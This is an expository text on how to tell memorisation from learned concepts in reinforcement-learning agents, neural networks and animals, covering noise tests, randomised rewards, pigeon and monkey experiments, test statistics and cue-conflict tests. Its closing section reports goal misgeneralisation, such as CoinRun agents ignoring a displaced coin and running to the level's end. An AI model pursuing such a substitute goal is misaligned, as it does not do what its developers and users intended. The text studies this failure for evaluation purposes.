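The Brute lost more than half its score in each of the five games, while DQN never lost more than 11%. Even without noise, the Brute beat DQN in only two of them. The count of 45 out of 55 comes from an earlier comparison with a different scoring method.

Noise can also reveal memorisation in neural networks. Machado and colleagues reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone, who in 2015 tested networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm on 61 Atari games. Networks evolved without noise did much worse when the testers added even mild noise. Networks evolved with noise coped better with it but scored lower in games without noise.

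### Memorised mazes under noise

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tried the same disturbances on their maze agents, which they could also test on new mazes. Their simplest maze is an open room of nine by nine squares with five objects. Two are worth +1, two are worth −1, and the fifth, a key, is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point if it has not reached the key after 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it bumps into a wall.

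One study trained agents without noise, then scored them on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting squares, or both. Agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly on new mazes but still scored high on the training mazes under all of these disturbances, so the tests did not reveal their overfitting. The noisy scores came close to the scores on new mazes only when the training set was large enough for the agents to generalise, which took about 100 mazes in an open room and more than 1,000 in a harder version with corridors.

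No level of stickiness separated agents trained on 10 mazes from agents trained on 10,000 in either version the experimenters tried. In the first version, a stickiness of 0.99 means the game almost always carries out the action the agent chose one step earlier. Agents still scored nearly as well as before, because an action that made sense one square ago usually still makes sense. In the second version, a stickiness of 0.99 means the game almost always repeats the action it last carried out. This leaves the agent standing still for almost the whole episode, so every agent fails, whether or not it has overfitted. The formula from Machado and colleagues matches the first version, but they also write that the delay before an action takes effect follows a geometric distribution, which is true only of the second. Anyone who reports a stickiness value should therefore say which version they used.

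Random starts were somewhat better at exposing memorisation. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues followed one agent that had trained on 10 corridor mazes, each 13 by 13 squares. On one of its training mazes, it collected both good objects and reached the key in about 30 steps. With sticky actions it took about 45 steps, correcting its course whenever the game pushed it the wrong way. When it started the same maze from a distant corner, it stayed stuck until time ran out. Its penalties correspond to more than 130 bumps into walls. An agent trained on 10,000 mazes reached the key from the same corner in about 10 steps, although it skipped one of the good objects.

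### Why a memorised maze can survive disturbance

A network can memorise a whole maze instead of a single route through it. In the open room, the agent can stand on at most 81 squares, and each of the four objects other than the key is either present or gone. That makes at most 81 × 16 = 1,296 situations per maze, or about 13,000 for ten mazes. The agents trained for about a billion steps, enough to visit each situation about 77,000 times if the visits are evenly spread. Sticky actions and random starts only move the agent from one of these situations to another. If the network has stored a good action for every situation, these disturbances won't reveal that it has memorised the maze.

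The network does not need to have encountered every situation. During training the agent samples its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, so it often strays from its best route and learns how to get back. Neural networks also tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so an action learned for one square often carries over to the next. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues describe the result as a "soft" lookup table. This table may not cover the far corner of a corridor maze, because the agent rarely went there in training.

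An agent can also combine general skill with memorised facts. Another of their agents had trained on 1,000 mazes with randomly flipped rewards, so it had to memorise which objects were good in each maze. On a training maze, it coped with both sticky actions and a new starting square, except that a sticky action pushed it into one bad object. It had learned to navigate mazes in general, but random starts could not expose what it had memorised because it still recognised each training maze from a different square.

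A high score under sticky actions therefore rules out a replayed action sequence but not a memorised level. A low score doesn't prove memorisation either. The agent trained on 10,000 mazes lost a full point in one run because a sticky action pushed it into a bad object. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, where one wrong move can send the character off a pyramid, random actions can make even a skilled player lose a life.

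### Randomising the rewards

The second kind of test measures how much a network can memorise when memorising is the only way to score well. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues built their mazes with flipped rewards for this purpose. They varied the probability p of a flip, discarded mazes where every reward came out negative, and rescaled the others so that the maximum was always 2.1. Leaving those adjustments aside, an object whose normal reward is r has an average reward over many mazes of

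(1 − p) · r + p · (−r) = (1 − 2p) · r

At p = 0.5 the average is zero, so a high training score measures memorisation.

The table gives results for the open room, with normal rewards in all the new mazes. For each setting, the experimenters ran 20 training jobs and averaged the three with the highest training scores. The results therefore show what these networks can achieve, but a typical run may do worse.

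| Training mazes | p | Training, fully connected | Training, convolutional | New mazes, fully connected | New mazes, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
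| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With 10 mazes and random rewards, the convolutional agents scored a perfect 2.1 in training and −0.6 on new mazes. Both types of network could memorise up to 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, which, with five objects in each maze, means storing about 5,000 arbitrary signs. At 10,000 mazes, their training scores fell to 1.3 and 1.2. Adding noise during training did not prevent memorisation, since agents trained with random starts could still fit random rewards almost perfectly in the open room.

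Agents trained on random rewards still learned something general from the larger sets. A new maze has two good objects and two bad ones, so an agent that can reach the key but collects objects without telling good from bad should score around zero. An agent that never finds the key loses a point when time runs out. Scores in new mazes rose from −0.6 after training on 10 mazes to −0.1 after training on 1,000, which is consistent with the agents having learned to get around and finish a maze, even though they could not have learned which objects to collect.

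### Network structure and memorisation

A fully connected network has separate weights for each position in the maze, so what it learns about a bomb in one corner does not automatically apply to a bomb in another. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, which suits the normal mazes, where an object has the same value wherever it lies, but not the randomised ones, where an object's value depends on the layout of the whole maze.

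When the rewards were normal, convolutional agents did better on new mazes than fully connected agents at every training-set size. This does not seem to be because they had less room to memorise. The fully connected agents were slightly better at memorising 10,000 mazes with random rewards, so Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained larger convolutional networks. These memorised more than the fully connected networks, scoring 1.6 against 1.3 on the 10,000 training mazes, and also generalised better from 100 normal mazes, scoring 1.4 against 0.9 on new ones.

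The convolutional networks' advantage depended on how well their design matched the task. With 10,000 mazes and p = 0.2, the larger convolutional networks scored 1.7 on new mazes and the fully connected ones 1.4. At p = 0.4, where an object's usual value is a much weaker guide, the convolutional networks scored 0.6 and the fully connected ones 0.8.

### Random rewards in control tasks

Many control tasks have no objects whose rewards an experimenter can flip. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau adapted the test by dividing one of the agent's measurements into equal ranges, or bins. In Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, they used three bins for the angle of the pole. With probability p, each bin gets a random multiplier β between −1 and 1, which scales the agent's reward in that bin. The multipliers stay fixed for each training seed but differ between seeds.

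Since β averages zero, the average reward in a bin over many seeds is (1 − p) times the original reward. The general signal therefore disappears at p = 1 in this version, compared with p = 0.5 when the experimenter flips signs.

With one training seed, the agents learned the random rewards in both Cartpole and Thrower, the ball-throwing task. With 100 seeds they mostly followed the original reward, though in Cartpole performance collapsed when p reached 1. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau conclude that the network lacked the capacity to memorise the random rewards of 100 seeds. Another possible reason is that the agent could not tell the seeds apart. A Cartpole agent sees only the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, and similar values can occur under many seeds, whereas a maze agent sees the whole layout, which identifies the maze. If the Cartpole agent could not tell the seeds apart, the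 result is weak evidence of how much the network could store.

They also point out a problem with Cartpole. The original reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so an agent that finds any positive reward and tries to keep collecting it will also balance the pole. Since they scored the agents on the original reward, an agent that had learned only the random rewards could still do well.

The test gave clearer results with pictures. In a task where an agent uncovers a handwritten digit and names it, researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones. Agents could still memorise all 10,000 training images, though they needed a larger network to do so. They performed worse on new images as the share of random labels rose.

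### Able to memorise is not the same as having memorised

Success with random rewards shows that a network can memorise a training set of that size, but not that it did so on the real task. Convolutional networks could memorise 1,000 mazes with random rewards, yet the agents trained on 1,000 normal mazes had learned a rule that worked on new mazes.

Someone could run the same test on the 20 pictures at the fork by tossing a coin for each picture to decide whether left or right is correct. If a new agent still learns all 20 answers, the original agent's perfect training score is no evidence that it learned to recognise chairs, though it may have.

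Failure with random rewards can be more informative. The convolutional agents scored 1.2 on 10,000 training mazes with random rewards and 2.1 with normal ones. Memorisation alone is unlikely to explain the higher score, so those agents probably used some regularity that the mazes shared. That regularity could still be a cue that merely coincides with the concept. Random rewards may also make learning harder in other ways, so the lower score may understate how much the network can store.

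The evidence is mixed on whether networks learn a rule or memorise when they could do either. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports that people and networks both tend to learn simple rules that do not fully fit the data. But *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic problems with many wrong answers memorised the wrong answers faster than they learned the correct ones. These networks also developed a general solution internally, but fitting the wrong answers kept it from fully showing in their output. A network can therefore score low on new problems despite having learned a general solution.

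### Learning a rule and storing exceptions

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse this mixture mathematically. There is no agent or reward in their model, only examples with labels. Each example x is a list of d random numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε the label follows a rule:

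label = sign(w · x)

Each label follows a rule whose hidden weights w are the same for every example, except that with probability ε the label is a coin toss. The learner can only memorise these random labels as isolated facts, and nothing in the data marks which ones they are. A coin toss agrees with the rule half the time, so the training data look just like data in which a fraction ε/2 of the labels are wrong. Flipping maze rewards with probability p = 0.2 therefore corresponds to ε = 0.4.

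Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The memorisation error is the share of random training labels that the learner gets wrong, and the generalisation error is the share of new examples on which it breaks the rule. A learner that only multiplies the d numbers by weights and adds the results cannot make both errors small. If it learns the rule exactly, it gets half the random labels wrong.

More flexible learners can do both. The ones in the main analysis, known as kernel methods, compare an input with every training example and add up the results. The similarity ρ between two inputs is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For inputs with many dimensions, the theory allows a wide range of these methods to be represented by one formula for the influence of a training example:

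K(ρ) = μ₁² · ρ + μ⋆² · ρ²

The constants μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the two terms. With 10,000 numbers in each example, the similarity between unrelated examples is typically about 0.01. The first term is small at that similarity, but its contributions from many examples add up to capture the rule. The second term multiplies μ⋆² by 0.0001 for an unrelated example and by 1 for the training example itself, so the learner can use this term to correct the answer to one example with little effect on the rest.

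This also gives a simple picture of the soft lookup table in the maze experiments. An input with a similarity of 0.95 to a stored example still gets about 90% of that correction (0.95² ≈ 0.90), so a small disturbance would not be enough to lose the memorised answer.

The best balance between the two terms depends on how many of the labels are facts. For learners trained to minimise squared error, it is

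μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio is about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and about 5.3 when half are. At this ratio, the learner recalls every fact and reaches the lowest generalisation error this family of methods can achieve. In one case with 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per dimension, that error was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method of any kind. If the second term is weaker, the learner can match that error only by forgetting some facts, and if it is stronger, the learner remembers all the facts but applies the rule less accurately.

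A model can recall arbitrary training labels perfectly and still have learned the rule about as well as the data allow. The training set is enough to measure its memorisation error, but measuring its generalisation error requires new examples.

Farné and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were random labels on photographs of cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training images. They trained each network, froze everything except its final layer, and refitted that layer with different penalties on large weights. A stronger penalty discourages memorisation. In a two-layer network with random, untrained features, the version that did best on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. Training the two-layer network improved both its performance on new cats and dogs and its recall of the car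 labels. In a four-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs still reproduced every car label. The experiment does not establish that the extra depth was the reason.

The cars may have made this easier because they look different from cats and dogs, so the network could treat them separately. In the mazes, the exceptions involved the same objects as the rule, and memorising them came with a clear drop in score on new mazes. With 10,000 training mazes, flipping one reward in five lowered the convolutional agents' score from 2.1 to 1.5. The larger convolutional networks' score fell only to 1.7, and they also fitted more of the exceptions, scoring 1.8 on the training mazes compared with 1.6 for the smaller networks.

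## Testing with stimuli the agent has never seen

Training a network with random rewards shows whether it can memorise its training set. To find out whether an agent memorised its training set on the real task, an experimenter can keep the task the same and replace its objects or pictures with ones the agent has never seen.

Psychologists developed this method with animals. They train an animal on a few pictures until it does well, test it on new ones, then enlarge the training set and repeat. Plotting performance on new pictures against the size of the training set gives a curve like the ones for growing numbers of game levels.

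### How many pictures a pigeon can memorise

In 1984 Vaughan and Greene showed pigeons 320 pictures and rewarded pecks at 160 of them, chosen at random. The pigeons learned to tell the two halves apart, although no rule separated them. They still remembered some pictures when tested after two years, though later accounts disagree on whether that test used 160 pictures or 160 pairs. In *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons* (2005), Cook, Levison and colleagues point out that a pigeon could have scored above chance after memorising far fewer than 320 pictures.

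Cook and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how many pictures a pigeon could memorise. They assigned each picture at random to a left or right feeder, so the pigeons could learn the correct feeder only by memorising each picture. Each time a pigeon mastered a set of 20 or 30 pictures, they added the set to a growing pool and introduced another. After 700 sessions over three years, one pigeon chose correctly 73% of the time with a pool of 1,825 pictures, and a second chose correctly 76% of the time with 1,648.

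Some of those correct choices were lucky guesses. If a pigeon remembers a share m of the pictures and guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = m + (1 − m) / 2, so m = 2 · accuracy − 1

For the first pigeon, m is 0.46, which corresponds to about 840 pictures. Averaged over the last six months or so, the estimates were 822 pictures for this pigeon and 845 for the other. The formula assumes that a pigeon remembers a picture completely or not at all, but a larger number of half-remembered pictures would produce the same score.

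von Fersen and Delius, in *Long-term Retention of Many Visual Patterns by Pigeons*, tested what happens when animals that have only memorised meet new items. Three pigeons learned to choose any of 100 rewarded shapes over any of 625 unrewarded ones. The experimenters had picked the rewarded shapes at random, so there was no concept to learn. They then slipped new shapes into some of the pairs:

| Test pair | Correct on test pairs | Correct on familiar pairs in the same sessions |
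|---|---|---|
| Familiar rewarded shape, new unrewarded shape | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| New rewarded shape, familiar unrewarded shape | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| Both shapes new | 51.3% | 77.5% |

The pigeons chose at random when both shapes were new. When only one was new, they did about as well as usual or better, because remembering the other shape was enough. A tester who had replaced only one shape in each pair would have wrongly concluded that the pigeons had learned a rule and could apply it very well to new shapes. The same can happen with an agent, so a new-object test should replace every object that could let the agent answer from memory.

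The pigeons' accuracy also fell to chance when the experimenters showed familiar shapes at half their usual size. A test with new objects should therefore keep size and viewing distance as they were in training. Otherwise, a failure could be due to either the new objects or the change in apparent size.

### Same or different

A pigeon can also learn a rule about how two pictures relate to each other. In 2006, Wright and Katz compared pigeons with rhesus and capuchin monkeys on such a task. The animal saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. It had to touch the lower picture if the pictures matched and the rectangle if they differed. Training began with eight pictures, which make 64 pairs, 8 matching and 56 different.

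*Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (Katz, Wright and Bodily, 2007) describes a procedure for testing monkeys and pigeons with new pictures. Once an animal had mastered the first training set, it had six test sessions, each with 90 familiar pairs and 10 pairs of new pictures. The experimenters then repeatedly doubled the training set, up to 128 pictures for the monkeys and 1,024 for the pigeons, and repeated the test after every doubling except the first.

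Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, report that scores on new pairs rose from 50%, which is chance, to the 80–85% that the animals reached on training pairs. They later ran the same experiment with two birds of the crow family:

| Animal | Score on new pairs after 8 training pictures | Training pictures at which new pairs matched familiar ones |
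|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 50% | 256 |
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% | 128 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 |
| Black-billed magpies | above chance | 128 |

Because the training sets doubled in size each time, the pigeons' figure shows only that they needed more than 128 pictures and at most 256. Their scores on new pairs improved gradually. With 64 and 128 pictures, they scored above chance on new pairs but below their score on familiar ones (Goodman, 2011, *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)*). The nutcrackers' score on new pairs rose in proportion to the logarithm of the set size, so each doubling added about the same amount (*Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers*, 2016).

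Larger sets also meant more training. To separate their effects, the experimenters kept another group of pigeons on the original eight pictures and tested them at the same points. These pigeons never did better than chance on new pairs, even after seeing 420 of them in the tests, so practice alone had not taught them the rule. The one monkey trained the same way improved on the second and third tests but fell back to chance on the fourth, and nobody has explained why.

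The training procedure matters as well as the number of pictures. In a related task, matching-to-sample, the animal sees one picture and must pick the identical one from two others. Katz and colleagues report that pigeons trained on 152 pictures did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones, while pigeons trained on two did no better than chance. But three pictures were enough when a pigeon had to peck the sample 20 times before it could choose. Ducklings may need even fewer examples. Wright and Kelly describe an experiment in which newly hatched ducklings spent 25 minutes with one moving pair of objects, either matching or different, and then preferred to follow new pairs with the same relation.

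The pecking experiment also showed what the unsuccessful pigeons had memorised. Three cartoons, of an apple, a duck and some grapes, make 12 possible displays, and each pigeon trained on only six. A pigeon that had learned rules such as "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck" would have succeeded on the other six, which call for the same rules. Pigeons that had pecked the sample once or not at all failed on them, so they must have memorised each display as a whole. A chapter of *Avian Visual Cognition* describes an intermediate group that seemed to have learned partly the concept and partly the displays. Testing an agent on new arrangements of familiar objects, before introducing any new objects, can likewise show whether it has memorised objects or whole scenes.

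Katz and colleagues credit an animal with an abstract concept only if the test pictures are new and unlike the training pictures, no test picture appears twice, and the animal scores as well on new pictures as on familiar ones. They apply these standards to an experiment by Blaisdell and Cook (2005), in which pigeons learned to tell same from different with coloured shapes and then did so with new colours, shapes and sizes. They object that the transfer was incomplete, that some of the new colours may not have looked new to the pigeons, and that the pigeons saw the same test items repeatedly.

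Repeating a test stimulus matters with animals because they keep learning during the test. But an experimenter can freeze an agent's network so it learns nothing lasting from the repeats.

### Agents and new objects

*Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020) tested reinforcement-learning agents in much the same way. In a simulated room, the agent looks at three household objects in turn and receives a nonsense name for each, such as "dax". The objects then move to new positions, and the agent is told to pick up one of them by name. It earns a reward of 1 for lifting the right object, and an agent that picks at random succeeds a third of the time. The names change at random in every episode, so remembering them from one episode to the next doesn't help. The concept is the general skill of attaching a new name to its object.

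The researchers trained agents on sets of 3 to 30 objects, froze the agents, and tested them on 10 objects they had not trained on. Agents trained on 20 objects were almost perfect with the new ones. Smaller sets gave somewhat lower scores, but scores dropped sharply only when every training episode had used the same three objects, a boat, a book and a bottle. The agents still relied on the room containing three objects, as it always had in training. When it contained five familiar objects, they succeeded about 70% of the time, and with eight, about 50%.

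In a harder test, the agent saw three objects from categories absent from training, heard their names, and then had to extend one of the names by picking up a different object from the same category. Agents with the usual training succeeded about 55% of the time, against a chance level of 33%. Correcting for guesses as with the pigeons, but with three options, gives (0.55 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), so the agents behaved as if they knew the answer in about a third of episodes. Hill and colleagues then trained agents on episodes in which the object to pick up was always a different example of the category. Success with new categories rose to 88%, or about 82% after the correction. The first score was therefore low because the earlier training had rewarded agents only for matching a name to the exact object they had seen.

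The results were weaker in a second simulated environment, where the agent chose between two objects. Five training runs of the same kind of agent, with a smaller memory, averaged 80% on familiar objects and 65% on new ones. The standard deviation between runs was 32 percentage points for new objects, so that average was only about one standard error above chance (50%).

Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, built 13 tasks for reinforcement-learning agents, each with held-out objects or images. In one task, which is close to the pigeons' same/different task, the agent sees two images separated by a delay and must indicate whether they differ. None of the agents generalised fully on the harder tasks. The held-out versions also changed the scale of each task, for example the length of a delay, so the drop in score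 cannot be attributed to new objects alone. Scores fell further when the new scale was outside the training range than when it was within it.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, carried out a more extreme version of the test. They used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, so their networks did not have to explore or work out which action had earned a reward. They withheld 0, 50, 85 or 95 of 100 written symbols from training, then tested the networks on problems made only from the withheld symbols. When they withheld none, they tested on new problems with the same symbols. The four tasks included same/different judgements and completing patterns such as ABA. In the same/different task they also tried withholding 98 symbols, which left two for training and only four possible ordered pairs.

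The researchers' own network scored at least 95% on every task and every split. Several standard designs did well when training included more symbols, but all of them failed on the most extreme splits. The new network stores each symbol in a memory next to a label it generates. The part that produces the answer receives only these labels and a measure of how closely the current symbol matches a stored one, so it cannot tie its answer to a particular symbol. The design also builds in the comparison of two symbols, which is most of what a same/different task requires.

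### Forty new pictures

Suppose the agent at the fork, which turned correctly for all 20 training pictures, now faces 40 new ones. Half show chairs and half show other things. Within each group, half the pictures come from the blue room and half from the yellow, so an agent that goes by background gets exactly 20 right. (Tests that set one cue against another extend this idea.) The numbers of chairs and other things should also be equal, because with 14 chairs and 26 other things, an agent that always turned right would score 26.

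The agent gets 26 right, or 65%. If it were tossing a coin for each picture, the probability of 26 or more correct turns would be

P(X ≥ 26) = [C(40, 26) + C(40, 27) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 turns are correct. That is below the customary threshold of 0.05, and it would be easy to report that the agent has learned something about chairs. A more useful figure is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate behind a score:

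| Correct out of 40 | Probability of doing as well by guessing | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.04 | 50% to 78% |
| 36 | 1 in 11 million | 77% to 96% |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 91% to 100% |

A score of 26 is weak evidence because it fits a true success rate of either 50% or 78%. By the formula used for the pigeons, an agent with a rate of 50% knows the answer to none of the new pictures, while one with a rate of 78% knows more than half. A score of 36 rules out guessing, and so rules out a lookup table that can only guess on new pictures. An agent that fails on one new picture in twelve could still get a perfect score.

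Testing on more pictures narrows the interval. With 260 correct out of 400, the score is still 65%, but the interval runs from about 60% to 70%, which is clearly above chance and below the agent's score in training.

### Counting pictures instead of episodes

It is tempting to get those 400 results by showing each of the 40 pictures ten times, from different distances and angles. But an agent that fails to recognise a beanbag as a chair from one angle will probably fail from the others, so the extra episodes add little. If there are n pictures with m episodes each, and r is the correlation between results on the same picture, the test is worth about as much as

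n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent pictures. With 40 pictures, 100 episodes each and a correlation of 0.5, the 4,000 episodes are worth about 79 pictures. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 40. Someone who treated all 4,000 as independent would report 65% with a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is far too narrow. A simple remedy is to average the results for each picture and analyse the 40 averages. For a language model, the counterpart of a new picture is a problem with altered numbers or wording.

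Hill and colleagues ran thousands of test episodes, but all the episodes with new objects drew on the same ten. Even if those ten were a random sample of household objects and the agent handled them all, the lower end of the Wilson interval for the share of such objects it could handle would be about 72%. Pairs cause a similar problem, because 64 pairs can come from only eight pictures. Wright and Katz avoided this by building the 60 pairs for each test from 90 new pictures and using each picture in only one pair.

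Testing one agent on 40 pictures gives evidence about that agent only. Supporting a claim about a training method also requires testing several separately trained agents. If the experimenter uses the 40 pictures to choose the best of many agents, the chosen agent's score will overestimate its ability, so its final test requires another 40 unseen pictures.

### Resemblance to stored pictures

Scores between chance and the training score, which psychologists call partial transfer, are hard to interpret even when they are high. Katz and colleagues imagine an animal that scores 90% on familiar items and 70% on new ones, where chance is 50%. The animal might apply the concept half the time, or it might have no concept and respond to new items that look like ones it has stored.

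A learned concept and memorised samples can produce the same average score at the fork. An agent that uses the concept to recognise 12 of the new pictures and guesses on the other 28 will get 12 + 14 = 26 right on average. An agent that has stored the 20 training pictures will get the same average if it finds a close match with the right answer for 12 of the new ones and guesses on the rest.

*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to match red and green and then did well with yellow and blue. Researchers mistook this for evidence that the birds had learned a concept. Pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the test colours were not very new to them.

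The way a neural network's input is encoded determines how much a new object's resemblance to familiar ones can help. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) considers a network in which every object has its own input unit. If an object never appeared in training, its unit's connections remain untrained, so nothing the network learned about other objects applies to it. If objects are instead patterns spread over many shared units, a new object's pattern overlaps with old ones, and learning can carry over. Geiger and colleagues found that networks could then learn a general rule of equality. They tested this, again without reinforcement learning, on objects absent from training, because any object shared between training and test would have let the network rely on memorisation.

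When transfer is partial, Katz and colleagues enlarge the training set until the animals score as well on new items as on familiar ones. This standard is demanding, but it does not fully rule out resemblance as an explanation, because the more pictures an animal has stored, the more likely it is that a new one looks like one of them. Wright and Katz therefore also asked people to rate how similar the test pictures were to the training pictures. The ratings had little or no correlation with the animals' success, which counts against resemblance if monkeys and pigeons see likeness roughly as people do. The experiment with yellow and blue gives some reason to doubt that they do.

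An experimenter can measure how similar two pictures are to a neural network by comparing the activity they produce inside it, and can then sort the 40 new pictures by their distance from the nearest training picture. An agent that relies on resemblance should do worse as distance grows, while one that has learned the concept should do about equally well at every distance. Suppose the agent got 16 of the 20 closest pictures right and 10 of the 20 most distant. That pattern suggests resemblance, but if distance made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the closest pictures would still occur about 5% of the time, so settling the question would take a larger test.

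A bigger change of material makes the contrast sharper. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, took an image network that had already learned from a large collection of captioned pictures and trained it further, with labelled examples, to tell whether two objects were the same. They did this separately with four kinds of object, using 1,200 objects of each kind for training. All the test objects were new, and guessing would give 50%:

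| Trained on | New squiggles | New handwritten characters | New coloured shapes | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The network trained on coloured shapes scored perfectly on new coloured shapes but at chance on squiggles. An ordinary test with new objects would not have revealed this failure. Tartaglini and colleagues found that such networks tend to compare colour and texture, which squiggles lack, and learn to compare outlines only when no other cue is available. A bias towards one of the two answers also caused part of the failure. The figures are medians of five runs, and one of the five networks trained on squiggles did much worse than the other four on other kinds of object.

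Song (2024), in *Stimulus-dependent emergence of understanding the same-different concept in budgerigars*, describes a related test that trains animals to match by shape and then tests them on matching by colour. Some psychologists doubt that success even on new items shows a concept of sameness, because an animal may just perceive that two things look alike. *Learning same and different relations* (2021) concludes that many species share a sense of similarity but that abstract representations of same and different are much less widespread.

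The chair task differs from these in that it tests a mainly perceptual concept. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2020) separates relational concepts, such as same and different, from perceptual ones, which group things by how they look. Chairs mostly look like other chairs, so an agent that compares the right features is already using much of what people use to recognise them. Its success on new chairs depends on which features it compares and how much they can vary before it stops recognising a chair. An agent trained on ten wooden dining chairs may turn correctly for every new dining chair and still go the wrong way at a beanbag.

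## Telling the intended concept from a cue that coincided with it

A good score on ordinary held-out samples doesn't rule out that the agent relies on a coinciding cue, because the cue accompanies the right action in those samples too. Wall colour at the fork and the coin's fixed position in CoinRun are both such cues.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for a substitute goal, such as reaching the end of the level, is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level never penalises an agent for pursuing the substitute goal as well as possible. According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), if two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation but not elsewhere, training can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one. The proof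 does not establish how likely this is.

### Making the rules disagree

A cue-conflict test presents samples on which the candidate rules call for different actions:

1. List the rules that give the right action on every training sample. Obvious candidates are colour, position and size, along with anything that shares a cause with the right answer.
2. Build new samples on which these rules disagree, and keep everything else as it was in training.
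3. Freeze the agent and count how often it follows each rule.
4. Test the same agent on new samples where the rules agree, to check that it can still do the task.

Two features can coincide because they share a cause, which is easy to overlook. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness does not cause traffic, but both follow the daily cycle of sun and human activity. A policy that has learned to link them may fail on the night of a special event, when traffic is heavy even though it is dark.

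For the agent at the fork, the test needs 20 new chairs in the yellow room and 20 new objects that aren't chairs in the blue room, so that going by colour always gives the wrong answer. Suppose the agent gets 38 out of 40 right (95%) on new pictures with the usual backgrounds, but 10 out of 40 (25%) on this test. The 95% Wilson interval for the 25% score runs from 14% to 40%, so guessing alone is an unlikely explanation.

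If the agent goes by the object in a share *a* of pictures, by the background in a share *b*, and guesses on the rest, then

score with usual backgrounds = a + b + (1 − a − b) / 2
score with switched backgrounds = a + (1 − a − b) / 2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Adding them gives a = 0.95 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.20. The agent behaves as if it used the background for 70% of pictures and the object for 20%, and guessed on the other 10%. This assumes that the agent uses the same mixture on both sets and no other rule.

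The test objects have to be new. Editing the 20 training pictures so that each object appears in the other room would be easier, but an agent that had memorised the objects would pass that test. The test also shouldn't use green walls, which would remove the colour cue without making it point to the wrong answer. If the score then fell to 50%, we couldn't tell whether the agent had followed wall colour or memorised the objects.

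Each additional possible cue doubles the number of combinations. If the photographer also used a flash in the blue room only, object, background and flash form eight combinations, and the training set contains two of them. Equal numbers of all eight would separate the three rules. A cue that nobody thought to include can still go unnoticed.

### The displaced coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Memorised levels are an unlikely explanation, because in the earlier CoinRun experiments about 8,000 levels were enough to nearly close the ordinary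 generalisation gap for this kind of network.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, which makes the raw success rate misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with the same numbers of levels and steps:

| Player | Levels in which it got the displaced coin |
|---|---|
| Trained agent | 59.13% |
| Script that moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |

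The trained agent therefore failed to get the coin in about 41% of levels, only 3.6 percentage points better than a script that doesn't use the screen as input. The agent may have this small lead because it is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

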